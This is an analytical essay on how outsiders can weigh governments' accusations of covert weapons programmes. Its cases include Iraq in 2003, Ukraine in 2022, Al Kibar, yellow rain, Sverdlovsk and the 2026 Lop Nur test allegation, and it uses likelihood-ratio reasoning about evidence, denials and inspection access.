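The fourteen other members of the Security Council replied to Powell. Britain, Spain and Bulgaria took his case as further proof that Iraq was in breach of its obligations. The other eleven wanted the inspections to continue, and most asked for the inspectors to receive and check his material. Several of them half believed him. Angola's minister called the intelligence compelling, and France's foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, thought Iraq might have significant stocks of anthrax and botulinum toxin.

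Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, said that the American findings partly matched his own government's because the two governments had shared information closely. Their agreement was therefore weak confirmation. Curveball was an informant of the German foreign intelligence service, which had passed his reports to the Americans.

By then, the inspections were producing evidence that did not depend on secret sources. Mohammed Aldouri, Iraq's ambassador, told the Council that inspectors had made 575 visits to 321 sites, starting with those Bush, Tony Blair and the CIA had named, and had found none of the allegations true. Aldouri (2003) complained in a later letter that he had been given seven minutes to answer a 90-minute speech. He was not a neutral witness, but a month after the speech the IAEA reported 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites and "no evidence or plausible indication"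 of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

Suppose the inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of finding something if a programme existed and would find nothing if it did not. Their failure to find anything then multiplies the odds that a programme exists by 0.4. A listener who had raised the probability they gave it from 20 to 43 per cent because of the accusation alone should lower it to 23 per cent.

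### What the inquiries found

According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, the Survey Group found after the invasion that Iraq had no biological stockpile, no mobile weapons factories and no substantial chemical stockpile, and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. The agencies had been right that some of Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the UN allowed.

In Britain, Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service, led a review of the intelligence behind the government's public dossier of September 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), his committee found that the Secret Intelligence Service had relied too heavily on questionable informants and had failed to check their reports properly. The dossier also left out the warnings that accompanied the secret assessments. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2004) quoted Butler's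 conclusion that readers might have thought there was "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case". He said in particular that the dossier should not have included the claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes.

Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The damage came from giving lay readers conclusions without the qualifications officials would have seen. An article on openDemocracy argued that the omission would have left questions about some of the dossier's claims even if troops had found weapons in Iraq.

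The American commission told the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgments about Iraq's suspected weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. But analysts had come to presume that Iraq had the weapons, and were in effect demanding proof that it did not. They had then failed to tell policymakers how little evidence they had. The president's daily briefing made this worse, because a series of short articles on one subject looked like mounting evidence even when they all drew on the same source.

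The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments, although its mandate did not cover how politicians used those judgments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) thought a passage near the end of the commission's chapter on Iraq was more damning. It described how two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability had lost their positions for "causing waves". One had reported his doubts from Iraq some months after the invasion, so the episode cannot explain Powell's speech, but it suggests that the agency was slow to welcome corrections.

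If the inquiries are right, the agencies mostly believed what they told the politicians. Heavier penalties for lying would not have prevented the mistake.

### What a track record is worth

America's false charges about Iraq's weapons gave listeners good reason to distrust its next accusation. Someone who raised their estimate of Washington's rate of false charges from 5 to 30 per cent should be 43 per cent confident that the same accusation is true, instead of 82 per cent.

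Estimating how often an accuser charges innocent states takes a long record. Suppose an accuser has considered ten innocent states and accused none of them. This would happen about 60 per cent of the time if its false-charge rate were 5 per cent, and about 6 per cent of the time if the rate were 25 per cent. The clean record is therefore about 11 times as likely under the lower rate. That is useful evidence, but outsiders can seldom collect ten such cases because they rarely hear of accusations that a government considered and dropped.

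Some accusations are never fully resolved. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, the Arms Control Association reported. According to RFE/RL, he judged that no stocks remained but could not say definitively whether any weapons material had left the country before the war.

After missing a real programme, an agency may also be unusually likely to report one that doesn't exist. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Americans discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. The commission found that in 2002 analysts feared a similar surprise and discounted evidence that the tubes were for rockets.

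### The warnings about Ukraine

From late 2021 the American and British governments warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In December American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British Foreign Office said that Moscow wanted to install a friendly leader in Kyiv, and named a possible candidate. On 3 February Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, said that Russia planned to film a staged Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence, Price replied that his statement was the declassified information. Lee reminded him of the earlier claims about Iraq's weapons.

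Others besides Lee doubted the warnings. President Zelensky complained in late January that foreign talk of imminent war was causing panic. The head of the French armed forces admitted afterwards that French intelligence officers had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine. Russia denied planning an invasion. Press reports had named 16 February as a likely date for the attack, but that day passed without one. Russia invaded on 24 February. The warnings were right about the invasion, although many American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

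### Telling the two cases apart

Outsiders had no access to Russian plans in January 2022, just as they had none to the informant Curveball in 2003. But commercial satellites and people with mobile phones had recorded the Russian build-up, so only its purpose was in doubt. In Iraq, it was unclear whether the alleged weapons activity was happening at all, and inspectors had looked for it without finding it.

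Events would also test the warning about Ukraine within weeks, whether or not the United States wanted them to. In 2003 the inspections were the test, and Powell argued against giving them more time. If Russia had not invaded in 2022, though, the United States could have defended its prediction by saying that its warnings had deterred Russia. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told the Security Council a week before the invasion that he would be relieved if Russia proved the prediction wrong.

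The accusers had different motives too. Powell was seeking support for a war his government was ready to fight. President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, and a false alarm would have embarrassed him. He still stood to gain from the accusation, since fear of Russia would unite NATO and turn Europeans against a new Russian gas pipeline.

A government's precautions would not have helped an outsider much in judging whether its warning was true. The United States and Britain withdrew embassy staff from Kyiv in early 2022, which they would hardly have done as a bluff. American soldiers also entered Iraq in 2003 with suits to protect them against chemical attack. In both cases the precautions showed that the government believed its own warning, but the warning about Iraq was wrong.

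The doubters' reasons were more informative. The people who knew most about centrifuges disputed what the aluminium tubes were for, and Powell mentioned the dispute in his speech. Many who doubted the warnings about Ukraine accepted that the troops were there but argued that an invasion would be a blunder. That was a reasonable guess about President Putin's judgment, but it did not challenge the evidence.

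These differences would have justified much more confidence in the Ukraine warning than in the Iraq accusation, but not certainty. However, they are easier to spot now that the outcomes are known, and two cases are too few to show how reliable such signs are.

### "Trust us, we cannot show you"

A government that accuses another on secret evidence is usually making an argument of this kind:

1. We have secret evidence that the accusation is true.
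2. We would lose the source if we showed it to you.
3. Our analysts have understood the evidence correctly.
4. We are giving you their conclusion accurately, including their doubts.
5. Waiting for proof that you can see is more dangerous than acting now.

Therefore you should believe the accusation and act on it.

A government that says it has secret evidence usually does have some. A government with none could say the same, but inventing a charge outright is risky, because many officials, and often legislators and allied agencies, would expect to see the file. In the case of Iraq, intelligence agencies had thousands of pages of material, though much of it was worthless.

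The claim that disclosure would destroy a source is harder to accept when the accuser will not show the evidence even to a discreet inspector. The accuser can answer that small groups also leak, and that any detail may identify an agent if only three people knew the secret. This is sometimes true, but it justifies silence only about that agent's reports, not about how many sources there are or whether the agencies disagree.

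The obvious objection to trusting the analysts is that they had full access to the evidence on Iraq and were wrong. The accuser's best reply is that agencies have since tightened their rules on sourcing and dissent, and that the Americans and British were right that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. An outsider cannot see whether analysts followed the rules in a particular case, but can ask whether the accuser's own officers have questioned the main informant. An honest answer would have damaged the case against Iraq, because American intelligence officers had not questioned Curveball, the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, before the 2003 invasion.

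The British dossier and Powell's reading of the second tape are reasons to doubt that officials pass on analysts' conclusions accurately. Officials can fairly reply that every public statement has to simplify, and that legislators and later inquiries can compare it with the original assessment, though this usually happens too late to help. A government could do better by publishing confidence levels and dissents with the accusation, as the American agencies did with their judgments on Iran in 2007.

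Even a sympathetic listener should end up less sure than the accuser. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 90 per cent chance each that the evidence exists, that the analysts understood it and that officials reported it accurately. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three hold is about 73 per cent. Suppose also that the listener would share the accuser's 95 per cent confidence if all three held, but would return to 20 per cent if any did not. The listener should then be about 75 per cent sure that the accusation is true.

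The danger of waiting is separate from the question of whether the accusation is true. Powell asked whether the world should take the risk that Saddam Hussein would one day use his weapons at a time and place of his choosing. This argument would justify acting on any accusation that was frightening enough, however improbable, and it leaves out the people a mistaken war would kill. But waiting can be disastrous too, as it was for Ukrainians who dismissed the warnings and did not prepare. How sure a government needs to be depends on what it is about to do. If it thinks an accusation is 43 per cent likely to be true, it has ample reason to send inspectors or evacuate an embassy, but not nearly enough to invade.

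## What partial disclosure and independent checks can establish

Most accusers publish some of their evidence and hold back the rest. What they publish determines how far an outsider can check the accusation. Take again the state with the undeclared fermenter, and suppose a rival accuses it of growing anthrax there.

If the rival only asserts the charge and attaches a confidence level, outsiders have nothing to test except the rival's record. They can test more if it publishes a summary with details, such as that the tank arrived in March and that an engineer saw the cultures in June. They can then look for a shipment in March and ask whether the engineer could have been in the building. A sanitised image or intercept lets outside specialists argue about what the tank is or what a speaker meant, although the rival has chosen the extract. In a closed briefing, the rival shows a few governments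 or inspectors material that it would not publish. They can ask how many sources there are, but everybody else has to take their word for the answers.

Raw data are the unedited output of an instrument, such as the trace from a seismometer, which records ground movement. Outsiders can reanalyse the data and may get a different answer. They have most reason to trust the data when the accuser does not own the instrument. A physical sample, such as a swab from inside a tank, allows a stronger check because several laboratories can test it separately. Laboratory tests can show only what is on the swab, so outsiders also need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the swab since its collection, to know where it has been.

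This order is only rough, and a clear photograph can be better evidence than a contaminated sample.

### The reactor at Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The United States did not say publicly what the building was until 24 April 2008, when American intelligence officials briefed Congress and the press and released a narrated video. They said the building had held a nearly finished nuclear reactor, which Syria had built with North Korean help.

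The video contained more evidence than most public accusations do. Besides satellite images, it included photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. They showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and a grid of openings for fuel and control rods. The officials put this grid next to a picture of the reactor at Yongbyon, which made the plutonium for North Korea's bombs, and the two looked much alike. Another photograph showed a man whom they identified as a manager from Yongbyon's fuel plant, standing beside the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

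Outside specialists could compare the layout with what they knew of Yongbyon and match the building to commercial satellite images, but they could not establish who had taken the photographs or when.

The officials had weaker evidence that the building was for weapons, and argued this by elimination. The building had no power lines, so it was not there to make electricity. It was badly suited to research, and Syria had gone to some trouble to hide it. The remaining explanation was that it would make plutonium for bombs. But they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a bomb. They told reporters that they had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They also believed it was for weapons, but had only low confidence in that based on the physical evidence.

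Syria said the bombed building was a military one with no nuclear use. By the time IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, had complained that nobody gave him the information until after the bombing, when it was much harder to check.

The inspectors took samples anyway, and laboratories found many particles of chemically processed uranium in them. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, because the particles' shape and composition did not match the uranium used in munitions. The size of the building and the capacity of its water pumps also fitted a reactor. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

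The samples, which the United States had not chosen or handled, therefore supported the American claim about the activity. They were much weaker evidence for the claim about purpose, since reactor fuel would leave the same particles whatever Syria meant to do with the plutonium. In June 2011 the agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council over an undeclared reactor, not over a weapons programme. In September 2025 the agency reported similar particles at one of three other Syrian sites that it had long suspected of links to Al Kibar. Its inspectors had taken those samples only in 2024. The particles may help show where Syria handled uranium for the reactor, but they do not show that Syria was working on a bomb.

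### Yellow rain and the Sverdlovsk anthrax

Samples are much weaker evidence if the accuser does not know what they would look like if the accused were innocent. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, said the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were using fungal poisons against people in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft dropping a yellow material, followed by sickness and deaths. Haig's evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which an American laboratory had found high levels of trichothecenes, which some moulds produce.

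Other scientists obtained samples of "yellow rain" and found that the spots consisted largely of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Thomas Seeley, who studied bees at Yale, and their colleagues pointed out that the pollen came from local plants and that the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee digests them. They proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. In 1984 they went to Thailand to investigate, and a shower of bee droppings fell on them. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm that they contained the toxins.

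American officials had meanwhile suggested that the Soviet Union added the pollen to help carry the poison. This would explain why the samples contained pollen, but not why bees had digested it first. The United States never withdrew the accusation.

The samples had two weaknesses. Most had passed through several hands in a war zone before they reached a laboratory. Investigators had also collected few comparison samples from places where nobody reported an attack, so they could not say how often leaves would carry these toxins without an attack, or how strongly a positive sample suggested one.

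Bee droppings explain the yellow spots, but they don't rule out attacks on the Hmong. Some later researchers thought the refugees' testimony and medical records still pointed to chemical attacks of some kind. But Haig's specific claim, which he had said was supported by physical evidence, did not hold up.

The accusation over Sverdlovsk had the opposite outcome. In April 1979 people in this Soviet city, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax, and more than 60 died within weeks. The following March the United States publicly asked whether germs had escaped from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. That was a reasonable explanation, because anthrax is a disease of livestock and was known in the region. Several Western scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

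The victims' autopsies could help distinguish between the two explanations, because people who eat infected meat usually fall ill in the gut, whereas people who breathe in spores fall ill in the chest. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept autopsy tissue and hidden it from the KGB. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, they and an American colleague published their findings on 42 victims, all of whom had the chest damage caused by inhaling spores.

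Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military microbiology facility. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on 2 April 1979, shortly before the first cases. Tainted meat would not explain why the cases followed the wind's path. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that the facility had released the spores.

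Even this evidence proved the activity better than the purpose. The map and the tissue show that anthrax escaped from a military building, but a laboratory that was only testing vaccines could also have had a leak. People who knew the programme made the purpose clear. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak, and Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme, later wrote that the plant had been drying anthrax for weapons. Outsiders waited 13 years for Yeltsin's admission, and got it only because the government had changed.

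### The accusation over Lop Nur

In a more recent case, the accuser released more information almost day by day. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden the tests by decoupling, a way of muffling an underground explosion, and was preparing tests with yields (the energy released) equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

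Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes the accusation of a nuclear test as the first time the United States directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both countries have signed but not ratified the treaty, which is not yet in force. In 2019 the State Department said only that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, and did not call them a violation.

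On the first day, outsiders had an assertion, a date and reasons for caution. According to *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026), a report by the defence news site TWZ, neither the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 nor the Pentagon's report on China that December had mentioned any such Chinese tests. In October 2025, President Trump had announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 11 February 2026, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext to resume testing.

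The change of tone may also have an innocent explanation. The United States set off conventional explosives underground between 2021 and 2023 to learn what a hidden test looks like. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that analysts may have reexamined the 2020 data with better knowledge.

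The first independent check seemed to contradict DiNanno. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations from Vienna. In a statement released the same day (CTBTO, 2026), its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. But he also said it could detect such explosions from about 500 tonnes upwards. The network might have missed a smaller test, or a larger one that China had muffled, so the finding is weak evidence against either.

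On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, disclosed details that others could check. He told an audience at the Hudson Institute that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 Greenwich time. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw placed the event at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 720 kilometres away, and saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The station belonged to the international network, so the United States could not have invented the record.

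Floyd then issued a second statement confirming two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, since the first denied only that any event looked like a nuclear test. But Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the CTBTO took eleven days to mention the events.

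Yeaw used more cautious wording in Geneva the next week. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast as Arms Race Fears* quotes him as calling the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. His statement included the seismic trace itself, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a blog post otherwise hostile to the administration's motives. The United States had released raw data less than three weeks after its initial assertion.

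### What one seismic station can show

The data were real but sparse. According to Dengler (2026), in the newspaper column *Not My Fault*, the ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 registered magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so even the weakest test shook the ground more than 100 times as hard as the 2020 event.

Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes partly by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. An earthquake is a slip along a fault and tends to produce stronger shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves in this case, as it would after an explosion. But it said that an earthquake can look the same,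 particularly when only one good station has recorded it, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

If, hypothetically, 80 per cent of small explosions and 40 per cent of small earthquakes would leave such a pattern at a single station, the likelihood ratio would be 2. Someone who had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the event was an explosion should then raise that to 33 per cent, which includes the chance of a mine blast or military explosives as well as a nuclear test.

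The location is no more certain. Yeaw put the event at the test site. By Osugi's estimate, the coordinates Floyd gave are well over 100 kilometres from the site and about 60 kilometres from each other, but errors of that size are possible with only one station, and NORSAR said it could not pinpoint the location. This uncertainty affects the claim about who directed the event as much as the claim about what it was, because the Chinese state would be responsible for an explosion inside a military test site, while a mining company could have caused one 100 kilometres away.

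Some interpretations of the 12-second gap are also more certain than they should be. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper for the German research institute SWP, Rombach (2026) describes the events in one place as two explosions and in another as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity around it. He considers the pattern unlike an earthquake or a typical mine blast. But Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, and Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that paired shocks can come from a blast and a collapse "or simply from earthquakes". Rombach calls the evidence as a whole inconclusive, but he is firmer on these points than the organisations that analysed the signal.

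The date's value as evidence depends on whether the United States got it from other intelligence or from the shock itself, which it has not disclosed. If an agent or an intercept had pointed to 22 June 2020, and analysts then found an unusual shock at Lop Nur at the right minute, the two would support each other. If analysts took the date from the shock, it adds nothing. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was other intelligence. Washington could say whether the intelligence or the shock came to its attention first without identifying any source.

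The agreement on the day alone would be weak support, because small shocks are common in the region. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) re-examines the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June. Kitov wrote this preprint before knowing the time of the alleged test. The method compares each stretch of recording with the signals of known past events nearby, and detects resemblances too faint for the usual software. The organisation's analysts had listed one event in the area in those three days, and it was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's program found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, and Kitov thought this suggested mining and other industry.

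No analyst had reviewed these candidates, and Kitov did not identify any of them as a test. The known events came from a catalogue that started in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so the program was not searching for events that resembled a Chinese test. Liang cites two experts from an American weapons laboratory who think that comparing data with old tests could reveal new ones of a few tons at the same site. Anyone with recordings of the old tests could try this on the 2020 data.

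With enough data, seismologists can tell whether a shock looks more like an earthquake or a nuclear test. A larger shock, of magnitude 4.8, occurred near the test site on 27 February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings of it from across central Asia with older ones and found that the new recordings resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a paper from the Polish research institute PISM.

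### Why decoupling leaves the question open

In a decoupled test, the explosion happens inside a large underground space instead of in contact with solid rock. Less of its energy becomes seismic waves, so from a distance it looks like a much smaller explosion. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried this during the Cold War, and it worked.

This makes it hard to estimate the yield from the signal. NORSAR estimated that the 2020 event, if it was an ordinary explosion, was equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The State Department's figure is 10 tons. Rombach assumes that muffling reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, which gives a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. He argues that a yield so large "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because the conventional blasts the treaty allows are smaller. But the large yield depends on the assumption that China muffled the explosion, and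 the main reason to think it did is the accusation itself. Without that assumption, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told *Science*, a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal.

The accusation is hard to disprove with seismic data, because a strong signal would have counted as evidence of a test and the United States can explain a weak one as a muffled test. Powell's remark about Iraq's built-in alibi had the same problem. DiNanno's claim is easier to test than Powell's, because other kinds of evidence could still count against it.

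Satellite images did not settle whether China had carried out a hidden test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at the site. They drew no conclusion either way, since China could have used another part of the very large site, or a tunnel that showed nothing from above. If a hidden test had, for illustration, a one in ten chance of leaving a visible change between those two images, finding no change would multiply the odds of a test by 0.9, which barely lowers them. The database search was also weak evidence, because the databases did not contain the two small events that Floyd confirmed.

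Radioactive gas or dust would be the best evidence that an explosion was nuclear, because neither earthquakes nor chemical explosions produce it. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any. American aircraft routinely collect air samples to look for it, but officials have not disclosed whether the aircraft collected anything relevant in June 2020. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that China's earthquake agency has a dense seismic network whose recordings could settle what happened. China keeps most of those recordings from foreigners. International inspectors could also look for fresh underground cavities, but only once the treaty is in force, which requires nine more states to ratify it.

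Experiments can also narrow the uncertainty. On 30 September 2026 the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test. Such experiments give seismologists cases where they know the cause, which the yellow rain investigators lacked. Outsiders will benefit only if the United States publishes the recordings.

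Even proof of an explosion would not establish its purpose. Rodgers and Bermudez list four possible explanations for a very small nuclear test. China might have been checking that a warhead would not go off in an accident, improving its designs, learning how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or running a permitted experiment that released more energy than its designers expected. Rombach thinks a design test is most plausible because 200 to 400 tons is too much for a safety test, but that figure again depends on how much the explosion was muffled.

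Under the treaty, an experiment's purpose matters less than whether a chain reaction sustained itself, though even this criterion is somewhat disputed. A group of former officials and experts who advise the test-ban organisation said in a release (CTBTO, 2019) that all signatories understand the ban to cover explosions of any size. Rodgers and Bermudez reply in effect that the treaty never defined where a permitted experiment ends and an explosion begins. China and the United States could therefore agree on what happened in a tunnel and still disagree about whether it was a test.

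No other government had confirmed the accusation when PISM's paper appeared in mid-February. In March *The Washington Post* reported that American agencies believed there had been a series of very small tests at Lop Nur, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. This second assertion also comes from the United States, and outsiders cannot tell whether it rests on new evidence. The published data make a Chinese test somewhat more likely than it was before February 2026, but they fall far short of supporting Yeaw's first claim that almost nothing else could explain them.

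### Which claims each form of disclosure can support

| Form of disclosure | Activity | Purpose | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion with a confidence level | Only as good as the accuser's record | The same | The same |
| Summary | Gives outsiders something to look for | Weak, unless they can check the details | Weak, unless it names people or offices they can trace |
| Sanitised image or intercept | Strong for a distinctive object, such as a reactor vessel | Weak from an image; an intercept may state it, if it is genuine and clear | Fair, if it shows who is present or giving orders |
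| Closed briefing | Can be strong, but only for those present | The best chance of seeing agents' reports about intent | Can be strong, again only for those present |
| Raw data | Strong if the signal is large and several instruments recorded it | Very little | Indirect, through the location |
| Physical sample | Strongest, given a chain of custody and comparison samples | Some, if the material has few civil uses | Indirect, through where it came from |

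The evidence that outsiders can test best mostly shows activity. To establish the purpose of that activity, they usually depend on people who knew the programme, as they did on Alibek and Yeltsin.

Direction is often the easiest of the three to establish for a state-run site, once the activity and its location are certain. Nobody seriously thought a private company had built the reactor at Al Kibar. Direction is much harder to establish when the equipment is in ordinary commercial use and the owner may be working for a government, for itself or for both.

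## What a denial shows

Governments accused of a covert programme nearly always deny it, whether or not they have one. Suppose 95 per cent of guilty states and 99 per cent of innocent ones would deny the charge. A denial would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, and a listener who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of guilt should lower that estimate to about 19 per cent.

An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial, because an innocent state has hardly any reason to confess. When Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had secretly tried to make nuclear and chemical weapons, few governments doubted it. Silence is harder to interpret. Israel has never officially said whether it has nuclear weapons, but a state without any might also stay silent to keep its enemies unsure.

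Most accused states say more than "no", and the rest of the reply is often worth more than the denial.

| Reply | Example | What it gives an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | Russia on its plans for Ukraine, early 2022 | Almost nothing |
| Demand for proof | Iran on documents about weapons work | A test of how much the accuser will show |
| Alternative explanation | The Soviet Union on tainted meat in Sverdlovsk | Facts to check |
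| Counter-accusation | China on American plans to resume nuclear testing | A reason to examine the accuser's motives |
| Offer of access | Russia's display of its 9M729 missile in 2019 | Evidence, if inspectors can choose what to examine |
| Refusal of access | Iraq on its presidential palaces | Some evidence of guilt, depending on what else the site contains |

A state can give several of these replies at once. Demanding proof is easy, and a guilty state that gets an answer learns what the accuser knows. But an innocent state also needs that answer, because it cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. A counter-accusation can be true without clearing the accused. For example, the United States could want a pretext for testing, as China said, and still be right about Lop Nur.

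An alternative explanation is more useful than a bare denial, because it commits the accused to facts that others can check. Experts could compare Iraq's aluminium tubes with its declared rockets, and pathologists could check whether the Sverdlovsk victims had eaten the anthrax or inhaled it. A guilty state takes a risk by inventing a detailed explanation, so such an explanation deserves a little weight even before anyone checks it.

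### Why an innocent state may refuse access

Suppose that 60 per cent of innocent states and 10 per cent of guilty ones would open a suspected site. Then 40 per cent of the innocent and 90 per cent of the guilty would refuse, so a guilty state is 2.25 times as likely to refuse as an innocent one. A refusal should therefore raise a 20 per cent suspicion to 36 per cent, which still leaves innocence more likely than guilt. A guilty state is one-sixth as likely as an innocent one to offer access, so an offer should lower the same 20 per cent suspicion to 4 per cent.

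An offer to open a site is weaker evidence of innocence if the state has time to clean the site first. If half of all guilty states would open a site after six months' preparation, such an offer would lower the probability of guilt only to about 17 per cent.

The figure for innocent states can also be much lower than 60 per cent, for a reason given in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2019). Inspectors who can establish that a military base holds no banned weapons will probably also learn how to attack it. So under an arms-control agreement, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating ("transparency"), but not so much that the rival would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement ("security").

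Their model shows how much inspection the first requirement demands. If we ignore the discount that they apply to future gains, the inspected state will not cheat when

[s + (1 − s) × d] × R ≥ s × G − C

Here s is the chance that a secret effort produces a weapon in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded. R is what the state loses if the agreement ends, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and C is the cost of the effort. Success also ends the agreement, because in the model everyone can see a finished weapon.

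Suppose s is 0.2, R is 20, G is 70 and C is 2. The condition then holds only if d is at least 0.5, so the rival needs inspections with at least a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If inspections would dangerously expose the inspected state's defences only above 70 per cent, the two sides could agree on any chance between 50 and 70 per cent. If the defences would already be exposed at 40 per cent, no inspection scheme would satisfy both sides, and the state would refuse even if it had no wish to cheat.

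Coe and Vaynman's main example of an innocent refusal is Iraq, for which they draw on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes but also protected Saddam himself. On captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

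Senior American officials saw Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign of guilt, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. Other accounts suggest that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, and the recordings support them, at least on what worried him about inspections.

In the early 1990s Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. By Coe and Vaynman's account, it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, and it went on obstructing inspectors. Iraq therefore refused access both when it had a programme and when it did not, so outsiders could not have told from the refusals when it suspended its programmes.

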